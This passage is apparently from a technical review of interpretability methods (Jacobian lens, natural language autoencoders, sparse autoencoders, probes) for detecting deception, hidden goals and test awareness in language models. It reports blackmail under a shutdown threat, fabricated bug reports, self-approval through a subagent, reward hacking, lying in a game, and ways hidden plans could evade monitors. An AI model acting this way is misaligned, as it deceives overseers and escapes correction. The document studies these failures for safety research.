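The directions that matter for these tasks account for little of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the average activation for a concept, such as a country or a sport, and separated out the part they could build from 16 lens directions. This part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. But when they asked the model to think of an item and name it, swapping this part put the substituted item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. Representing this part accurately would therefore do little to reduce an SAE's reconstruction error.

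Nanda and two collaborators repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They confirmed the results for multilingual prompts and misspelled words, but not for poetry or arithmetic, possibly because of their own errors or the model's weaker abilities. On two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Their questions may have been too easy, or the middle step and the answer, such as France and Paris, may have been too closely related to tell apart.

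### "Fake" and "fictional" during a blackmail test

Gurnee and colleagues then looked for thoughts that models did not express during safety tests. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggested that the model recognised the scenario as artificial.

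To find out whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers chose 28 tokens such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". They removed their directions from the activations at every position, in the middle and later layers where the readouts make sense. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without the removal. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs. In most of the other runs, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons.

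Nanda warns that steering may have confounded this result. Removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake". Once a model has written that a scenario is a test, it may behave well because that sentence is now in its context. The removal might therefore change behavior by making such sentences less likely, whether or not it removes the belief that the scenario is a test.

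The original runs provide a partial check. In about 52 of them, the model never wrote that it was in a test, and it did not attempt blackmail in any of these. At the 7% rate that followed the removal, it would have attempted blackmail in about four. Nanda also expects that some of the effect is real. But those 52 runs may have come mostly from versions of the prompt that seldom lead to blackmail. A better test would ban the 28 tokens from the output and leave the activations unchanged.

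Another experiment had a stronger control. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had planted a bug and had to summarise its progress. Training reduced the average dishonesty score, where 0 is an open admission and 1 is a clear lie, from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The same removal left the untrained model at 0.25, so it did not make models less honest regardless of training. The removal could still have had its effect by changing the words that the trained model wrote.

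### What "fake" refers to

The lens showed the word "fake" in several other cases, and its meaning varied:

- Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results which alleged that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", apparently because the model took the results for a prompt injection. Its reply ignored them.
- Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as it changed course and "fake" as it wrote that it would "add" the bug.
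- The same model used a subagent to approve its own action and then treated the approval as coming from a human. The lens showed "fake" and "fraud" as it wrote the message.

In the first case the model had noticed someone else's deception, and in the other two the model itself was deceiving someone. An overseer needs to tell these apart, but the word alone doesn't distinguish them. Nanda rates the lens as clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. The prompt injection explanation impressed Nanda because a person reading the transcript might not think of it.

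Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to score evaluation awareness, by comparing the probability it assigns to "fictional" and "simulation" with the probability it assigns to 100 unrelated words. When they rewrote prompts from 11 sets of tests to look more like real use, the score fell on all 11, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. Natural language autoencoders had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6's transcripts as showing unspoken evaluation awareness. The score distinguished these from other positions with an AUC of 0.853. Because the flagged positions are so rare, an alarm based on this score would probably still produce many more false alarms than correct detections.

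### Two models with planted flaws

Researchers often test detection methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. One organism had learned that the reward models used in its training gave higher scores for certain details, such as chocolate in recipes. It added those details to raise its scores and hid this aim from users. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens at the start of the organism's replies to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests that invited the behaviour, such as one for a banana bread recipe, and questions about the model itself. "Reward" and "bias" appeared consistently among the top 25 tokens for all three kinds of prompt. Neither word appeared when they applied the Jacobian lens to a model without the planted aim, or when they applied the logit lens to the flawed model.

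This result is encouraging because SAEs and oracles can both miss a goal that never changes. The Jacobian lens can still reveal such a goal because it doesn't learn which activations are normal for the model. But we can't tell from the words "reward" and "bias" whether the model's goal is to please the reward models or to avoid their biases, or whether it only has information about those biases.

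The other organism had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The researchers first fine-tuned it on invented documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it began to cheat. Later safety training fixed its behaviour in chat but only partly in coding. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding prompts and made each reply begin with "I". When the prompt asked for a credit-card number checker, the lens applied at the "I" showed "secretly", "trick", "fake" and "fraud". In a normal model without the training, it showed "code", "request" and "prompt". Across the 40 prompts, words like "trick" and "fraud" were common in the organism and almost absent from the normal model.

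However, these words were already common after training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning. They might reflect a disposition the model picked up from the documents, or only its recent training on a lot of text about cheating. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that the subject can be identified with simple tools. Nanda raises the same concern about the reward-model organism, since a model with a narrow training history may represent that subject all the time. A hidden goal acquired during ordinary, varied training might leave much weaker traces.

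### What single words leave out

The lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it can't show a multi-token concept as a single item. In the blackmail test, "blackmail" appeared only as "black", and a reader had to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues tried a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the model's activations in passages where that word would come next, then calculated the direction that best distinguishes these activations from those for other words. This lens could show "blackmail" directly. But it is a predictor, and like the tuned lens it sometimes skipped to the final answer in early layers.

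Even complete words do not show how concepts relate. Gurnee and colleagues gave the lens to an automated investigator, which had to judge 18 claims about six transcripts from Opus 4.6. In one transcript, a hidden scoring rule rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model answered 42. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection". The investigator could not tell from these words whether the model knew it had met the hidden goal or suspected a test. The investigator scored 4.5 out of 10 on this transcript with the lens and 10 with natural language autoencoders. The two tools did about equally well on four of the six transcripts, although the answer key came from autoencoder results, which favoured the autoencoders.

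In roughly the first third of the network, most readouts are noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these layers lack content that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a variant that calculates the derivatives differently. It gives fewer incoherent tokens in early layers, with a larger advantage in larger models, so the noise is at least partly a fault of the original lens.

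The lens also leaves most of the activation unexplained. At any one position, about 25 lens directions are active above chance, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance. Much of the rest concerns grammar and formatting, which an overseer can usually ignore, but some of it might matter.

### Intentions the lens would miss

Models use some information that the lens does not show. For example, a model has to track the length of each line to wrap text at a fixed width. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a wrapped passage, it broke lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties did not move the line break. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model used the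 length in both cases, but the lens showed it only when the model had to report it or reason with it.

Misconduct that a model has practised could work like the line breaks. If training has often rewarded the model for skipping a slow safety check, it might skip the check without representing "unsafe" or "hidden" in a form the lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues accept this possibility and do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring.

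Averaging can also hide effects that occur in only a few passages. Suppose an internal direction strongly promotes the word "sabotage" in one passage out of 1,000 and has no effect in the others. Its average effect on that word is a thousandth of its effect in that passage, so "sabotage" would probably rank far down the list. A plan that becomes active only under an unusual trigger could therefore stay hidden, even while the model is carrying it out.

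The lens also labels a direction with the words that direction promotes, which may not be the words a person would use. A plan that affects only the choice between two lines of code might appear as "return" or "None", which an overseer would take for ordinary programming. If a model learned never to mention its plan, that might have weakened the link between the plan and its name. This doesn't always happen, since the reward-model organism had learned to conceal its aim and the lens still showed "reward" and "bias".

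Of the coding agents that write "all tests pass", the lens is most likely to work on the deceptive one, because that agent has to take into account both the failed tests and what the user will believe. The habitual agent writes the line whatever the log contains, so it may not need either fact in a form it could report. If training rewarded the deceptive agent's lie often enough, that agent might also come to write the line out of habit.

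## Whether a good objective guarantees a true description

The Jacobian lens labels each direction with the words it promotes, so the subject model's output determines the label. Most other methods have no such link between features and words, so they can keep exactly the right information and still describe it wrongly.

### Relabelled features carry the same information

Suppose an encoder $E$ turns an activation into features $z$, and a decoder $D$ uses the features to rebuild the activation or predict later text. Take any invertible function $g$, meaning that its output always determines its input. Replace the features with $g(z)$ and have the decoder undo the change first:

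$$z'=g(z),\qquad D'(z')=D\big(g^{-1}(z')\big)=D(z)$$

Both versions give the same decoder output for every activation. They also have the same reconstruction error, predictive accuracy and mutual information with any target, so an objective built only from these quantities must score them equally.

A sparsity penalty removes some of this freedom, because mixing features usually makes more of them active at once. But the loss doesn't depend on the names people give to features. Factor analysis has the same problem. It explains test scores by a few hidden factors, and it fits the scores equally well if those factors are rotated into new ones. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes a 1984 complaint by the statistician Brian Everitt that investigators name factors and then treat them as real things.

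Using words as the bottleneck doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose an activation equals +1 when a coding agent reports its test results honestly and −1 when it lies. One network describes +1 as "honest" and −1 as "lying", and another does the reverse. If each has a partner that learned to read its descriptions, both pairs rebuild every activation perfectly. Only something outside the loss, such as what the words meant to the networks before training, favours the correct pair. One possible check is to also score the descriptions with an independent reader, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) does. A reader that had not learned the reversed convention would rebuild the wrong activation from the reversed descriptions.

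### A reporter that answers as a human would

Human labels seem to fix the names, because a person decides which examples count as lying. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argued in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that labels leave a different ambiguity. In their example, an AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes a proposed plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show, and the system carries out plans whose predicted footage people like. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, could also produce such footage.

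To predict such footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some way. The developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases where people can tell what happened. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator answers by translating the predictor's representation of the room into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the footage, and gives that as its answer.

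| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label a person would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is plainly safe | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief plainly takes it | no | no | no |
| Hidden tampering makes it look safe | no | yes | yes |

If the training data contain only the first two cases, the reporters have identical loss. If the data also include a case of the third kind, its label is wrong, and training favours the human simulator because that reporter reproduces the mistake. Adding more labels of the same quality would therefore not help.

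Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so their argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, not that it usually will. They found it plausible at first that direct translation is the most natural way to answer, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on. They then considered ways to make training favor the direct translator and found possible failures in each. One idea is to reward answers that depend on the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator mostly ignores that state. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories consistent with the footage, so its answers would vary with the state without revealing what the state represents.

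The location of a diamond is an easy case, because everyone agrees on what the question means. Christiano and colleagues avoided questions about what an AI is trying to do. Labels for intent usually come from people judging behaviour, so a probe trained on lies that people noticed might learn to detect what people would call a lie.

### How natural language autoencoders work

Natural language autoencoders do without labels for individual descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two extra copies of the subject model and use them as follows:

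1. The subject model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation $h$ at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers.
2. The verbalizer, a full copy, receives $h$ in place of a word in a prompt that asks for a description. It writes an explanation $z$ of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, a copy without the later layers, reads only $z$ and estimates the original activation.

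Training minimises the squared distance between the original activation and the estimate. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\big],\qquad \text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

Here AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor and $\bar h$ is the average activation. FVE is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 if the estimate is always $\bar h$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning that gives a higher reward for a smaller error.

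Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in this objective requires the explanation to be readable, or even related to the activation's content, so they add a warm start and a penalty. For the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. Both copies first train on these guesses, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The penalty keeps the verbalizer's choice of words close to what it learned in the warm start. Without the warm start, some early runs drifted into garbled text while FVE kept rising, as we would expect from the relabelling argument.

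The researchers also looked for private codes. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, so the two copies were not relying on the exact wording. They could still be using a code in the content, because if the verbalizer always named the wrong king, the French translation would name the wrong king too.

### An audit, two edits and a suspicion of being tested

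Some of the best evidence for the explanations comes from an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim of pleasing reward models, like the model organism that added chocolate to recipes. It was first trained on invented documents listing 52 biases of such models. An AI auditor won if it discovered that the target had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. According to Anthropic, auditors with a natural language autoencoder won 12 to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data. Auditors without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

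The verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so its own weights held the same information about the biases. Some of what it wrote may have come from those weights and not from the activation, as happened with LatentQA decoders. That does little harm in an audit, which aims to find out what the model has learned. It would matter more to an overseer who needs to know whether the model is using that information in a particular reply. The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models.

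Editing an explanation tests its words more directly. When Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet it had to complete, the explanation of its activation mentioned a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed this to "mouse", passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. If "rabbit" had been an arbitrary code word, changing it to "mouse" should not have led the model to the new rhyme. However, the edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

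A second edit avoids that problem because it mentions no particular answer. In the test where a hidden scoring rule rewards even numbers and the user asks for an odd one, the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation, and the model gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the edited state affects the choice, but argue that it might represent the instructions, or be a disposition towards certain outputs, rather than a belief about the reward.

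The same question applies to evaluation awareness. The researchers read explanations at 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's replies and counted a transcript as showing awareness if any explanation referred to a test. Anthropic reports awareness in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, where the model never mentioned a test, and in 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It reports awareness in under 1% of ordinary conversations.

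Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect the belief. The measure was higher on tests than in real use. It generally fell when they rewrote tests to look more realistic, and it rose or fell when they steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. This objection is strong against the comparison with real use and the rewritten tests, but weaker against the steering, because the researchers built the steering direction from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. Even that direction could represent the topic of testing rather than a belief about the present conversation.

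### Claims that help without being true

The explanations contain many false statements about the text, and the reconstructor can use them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a single true claim worsened reconstruction most, followed by a false claim related to the text, then an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld attribute this order to how close each claim brings the reconstructor to the right activation, rather than to whether the claim is true. In a passage about a Korean dynasty, naming the wrong king from that dynasty still gives nearly the right activation.

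They make the same point about claims that describe the model's reasons. Suppose the first part of an explanation is that an activation responds to words such as "sorry", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the second could be false or missing without affecting the score. The deletion experiment can't settle this because it covered only claims about the input text.

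A July 2026 post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, shows that false details can contribute substantially to reconstruction. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in one autoencoder's explanations had no support in the text. Replacing these details with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. The author then added a reward for names and numbers that appear in the source. The share that did appear rose from 12% to 42%, but FVE barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. The reconstruction objective therefore gave almost no preference to the better-supported explanations. The experiment used one model, and its check only matched strings, so a name could pass even if the sentence containing it was false.

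Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured usefulness and truth separately. Given only an explanation from any of the four autoencoders Anthropic had released, another model could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But the text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the explanations' claims. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false and badly written claims increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant on Claude models. Neither result suggests that better reconstruction will eliminate false claims.

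Lek and colleagues also proved that the objective can give no credit to a true statement that narrows down the possibilities. With activations and estimates of length one, the lowest expected error after reading $z$ is

$$2-2\,\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[h\mid z]\big\rVert_2$$

which depends only on the average of the activations that fit $z$. Suppose an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the error is still 2, the same as with no explanation.

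Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation together with the explanation, and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. Knowing "horizontal" now helps, because the noisy copy may already suggest right over left but leave up as a possibility. The explanations stayed about as useful, and the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell:

| Subject model | Anthropic's release | Repeat of its recipe | Flow-NLA |
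|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Most claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues warn that their reward may also favour unsupported wording.

### Training from deliberately false descriptions

If the warm start ties the words to their meanings, a bad warm start should produce bad explanations. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested this in the summer of 2026, in a study that Lek and colleagues cite. They trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and changed only the guesses Claude supplied for the warm start.

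In their main experiment, Zhang and Turner asked Claude for guesses that were related to the text but false. For a text about a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Once training was done, another Claude model split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into statements and scored how true each statement was of its text. Zhang and Turner call true statements "plausible" because nobody knows for certain what the activation represents.

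| | Normal guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 61% | 33% |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible statements after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The version that started from false descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A person who saw only the reconstruction scores could not have told which version to trust. Reinforcement learning reduced the normal version's truthfulness by almost two thirds and very slightly increased the other's.

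Zhang and Turner suggest two possible reasons. The first is that a few true details account for most of the performance. Even Claude's false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the part of each guess about the text's ending reached 67%. The second is that false statements vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode. The false statements would then be a relabelling in ordinary English. In a quick follow-up, an autoencoder that began by attempting to quote the last 64 tokens also reached 67%. A new normal version reached the same score, but its explanations were quite different.

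Training removed some kinds of error. When every guess ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", the verbalizer stopped writing it within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into all its guesses, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned the city within the first 200 of 780 training steps. A sentence that never changes takes up space without helping to identify an activation. Training might remove a true sentence about an unchanging goal for the same reason.

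The test has limits. Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and the researchers used 20,000 documents where Anthropic's configuration used 100,000. Larger autoencoders can give more truthful explanations. Zhang and Turner report that the claims of Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 were plausible 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. That autoencoder explained 61% of the variance, less than either of theirs, so explaining more variance didn't go with more truthful explanations. The test also judged statements about the text, which people can check, and not statements about what a model intends.

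Anthropic advises reading explanations for themes and confirming the findings by other methods. This works when another method exists. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and its explanations kept describing the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Šekrst and Geld argue that the advice works best where overseers need it least, because with a hidden goal there may be no comparable evidence to check.

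### When different minds must share a variable

The relabelling argument shows that many sets of variables would serve equally well, but capable systems may still settle on similar ones. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of minds, given similar data, will converge on the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so babies must already have most of the candidate meanings. Researchers also find many human concepts inside neural networks, though there are exceptions, such as image classifiers that rely more on texture than on shape.

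Wentworth and Lorell give conditions that guarantee a shared concept. Alice and Bob each have a model of two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and make the same predictions about them. Each explains the observations with a hidden variable, or latent, and the two latents may differ. The theorems use two conditions on a latent $\Lambda$:

- **Mediation.** Once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent: $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$.
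- **Redundancy.** Either observable alone determines $\Lambda$, so the remaining uncertainty $H(\Lambda\mid X_i)$ is zero, or at most some small $\epsilon$.

A latent that meets both conditions is natural. For example, temperature is a natural latent for two separate regions of a gas at equilibrium. Either region alone is enough to measure it, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motion in one region gives no further information about the other.

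The first theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. This is because the mediating latent carries everything the two observables share, and the redundant latent consists of something they share. The second theorem is that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, since both trivially satisfy mediation, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from each one alone.

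The results also hold approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether most of the first batch were heads. By the theorem, someone who knows only the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

This limits which information two good models can differ on. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents for the same observables, each latent determines the other, so an invertible function like $g$ above relates them. But Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The guarantee also assumes that both agents make the same predictions, and an overseer who can't follow the plan for the diamond doesn't predict what the system predicts.

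### Whether intent and deception qualify

Intent can satisfy redundancy if it lasts and often shows. Suppose half of all coding sessions involve a hidden order to sabotage, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given session has the order. An agent with the order plants a recognisable flaw in each file with probability 0.1, independently, and other agents never do. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the two halves of a session. Seeing one half leaves about 0.95 bits of uncertainty about the order if each half has one file, but only about 0.02 bits if each has 50. In the 50-file case, by the first theorem, any latent that fully accounts for what the halves share would determine the order to within about 0.05 bits.

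If the agent instead waits for a trigger that never occurs in the record, the full bit of uncertainty remains no matter how many files there are, so redundancy fails completely for the agent's output.

Activations might still be redundant if the order is present at many tokens before the agent acts on it. The autoencoder results on this are mixed. In the language-switching case, explanations referred to the user's supposed language throughout the transcript, well before the model used it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recur at several tokens are more likely to be true. But when Opus 4.6 wrote that it was in a test, explanations at the neighbouring tokens didn't mention this. When it silently replaced a tool's wrong answer with its own, references to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer. The activations at the other tokens may have lacked the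 information, or the verbalizer may have left it out.

Intent would almost certainly fail mediation. The two halves of a session also share a topic, a programming language and a style, so knowing the intent does not make them independent. A natural latent for the session, if one exists, would combine all of these. The first theorem requires the intent to satisfy only redundancy, but it requires the tool's variables to satisfy mediation, and a bottleneck makes them fall short of that by some amount. In the sabotage example, once the tool leaves out one bit or more of the information the halves share, the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the order.

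A single lie fits the redundancy condition less well than the order to sabotage does. Suppose a coding agent reads a test log, $X_1$, and writes a report, $X_2$, that says "all tests pass". Whether that claim is a lie depends on both the log and the report, and neither is enough to tell. A lasting policy of lying, like the order to sabotage, could be recoverable from each of two long records. For a single lie, the overseer would have to choose different observables, such as the activations at several layers while the agent writes the report. The lie would satisfy redundancy only if it were recoverable from each of those layers separately, which researchers can test on models that they know to be lying.

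## Tests on deception, refusal and hidden goals

Researchers can test whether a method keeps a variable that matters for safety by choosing a property they can label, such as whether a reply is a lie, and checking whether features learned without those labels reveal it. Most of these tests have used SAEs, so they evaluate reconstruction objectives. Predictive objectives have been tested only in the case studies of the Predictive Concept Decoder and in two benchmarks that included transcoders or activation oracles among other tools.

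If the features fail to reveal the property, there are four main explanations, and each predicts a different pattern of results.

| Explanation | What researchers should see |
|---|---|
| The property is absent from the model | A probe trained on the full activations also fails |
| The features dropped it | A probe works on the full activations but not on the rebuilt ones |
| It is split among many features | A probe works with many features but not with any single one |
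| Its feature has the wrong label | One feature tracks the property, but its label describes something else |

None of these patterns is conclusive. A linear probe may fail because the model stores the property non-linearly, or succeed because it detects something that usually occurs with the property.

### Lies that left "deception" features inactive

*The Secret Agenda* tested models with a hidden-team game adapted from the board game Secret Hitler. An invented transcript placed the model in the sixth round as the secret leader of the Fascists, with the other players demanding to know which team it was on. Answering honestly would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, although each was tested only 2 to 30 times.

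The researchers examined some of the lies with Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the examples. Of the features they expected to see, only one, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by turning more than 100 deception-related features down or up, but it kept lying. The technique could control a topic, since adjusting a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

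Wrong labels are a likely cause. The passages behind these labels were probably mostly about deception, such as a novel's account of a betrayal, whereas a player who says "I am a Liberal" can be lying without mentioning deception. The features may therefore detect the topic correctly but have labels that are too broad. Splitting could also explain the failed steering if the researchers adjusted one feature at a time while others carried the same information. The model may also have chosen the winning reply without representing it as deceptive. A probe trained on the full activations could have helped distinguish these explanations, but the study did not include one for the game.

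A second experiment in *The Secret Agenda* did not use the feature labels. The researchers gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared feature activations for the prompts on which it made the trade with those on which it refused. The two groups formed clearly separate clusters in plots. However, the features that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns". The prompts also varied in wording, so the clusters may reflect what the prompts said. The experiment also tested whether the model would make an illegal trade, not whether it would lie.

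*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports a more favourable result. At each layer, the researchers found the two SAE features that differed most between prompts telling the model to be truthful and prompts telling it to deceive. These features were strongly active under one instruction and nearly inactive under the other. Choosing features this way doesn't depend on automatic labels, but the features might be responding to the instruction itself. If so, they might miss cases where a model lies without being told to.

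Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features that seem to track reasoning respond to particular words instead. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, they selected features that were more active on reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90% of the features activated anyway. A mathematical analysis of a simplified case suggests this may happen because a sparsity penalty can favour a simple, stable cue over the varied internal activity that makes up the behaviour. Researchers could run the same check on deception features by inserting words from the deceptive instructions into honest conversations.

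### Harmful requests and the comparison with probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test that included the missing comparison. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The labels were based on the user's intent, so a harmful request was still labeled "harmful" when a jailbreak caused the model to comply.

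Smith and colleagues trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included jailbreaks absent from the training data and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. They expected SAE features to do well on these unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns than a probe that can use every number in the activation.

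Instead, a linear probe on the full activations generalized best, with an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. The original SAEs were trained on web text, and further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

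Because the probe succeeded, the result is probably not due to information missing from the activations. Feature labels don't explain it either, because the researchers chose features by how well they separated the examples, not by name. To measure how much information the SAE lost, they trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations. On familiar prompts, it scored only about 0.002 lower than the probe on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, it scored 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with the SAE trained further on chat. On these prompts, the probe misranked about one pair in 20 with the original SAE, compared with one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activations.

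The SAE therefore dropped some of the information but kept most of it. Single features failed more because the information was split across many features than because some of it was lost. Smith and colleagues consider it possible that even a perfect SAE would have no feature for harmful intent, because the model may not represent harmful intent as one basic concept. In that case the probe would be combining many concepts, and the SAE would be working as designed, but an overseer still couldn't find harmful intent in a list of features.

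Other comparisons mostly agree. According to Smith and colleagues, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports that probes on the full activations recognised answerable questions better than SAE features did within one domain, and that the features transferred inconsistently to other domains. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on many datasets and found that SAE probes rarely did better. The same team warns in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that an SAE's reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to its usefulness for other tasks. One study of requests related to biological misuse did find a slight advantage for SAEs when the researchers used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the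 prompt.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, made a similar comparison for lies told by the model. They used 1,000 examples from a general collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations to train two probes, one on the activations of Gemma 2 27B and the other on all 131,072 SAE features computed from those activations. They tested both on four kinds of lie from a different benchmark. To estimate the best possible result, they also trained new probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half. These new probes used the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last reply had been deceptive.

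| Kind of lie | Trained on other lies: activations | Trained on other lies: SAE | Trained on the same lies: activations | Trained on the same lies: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
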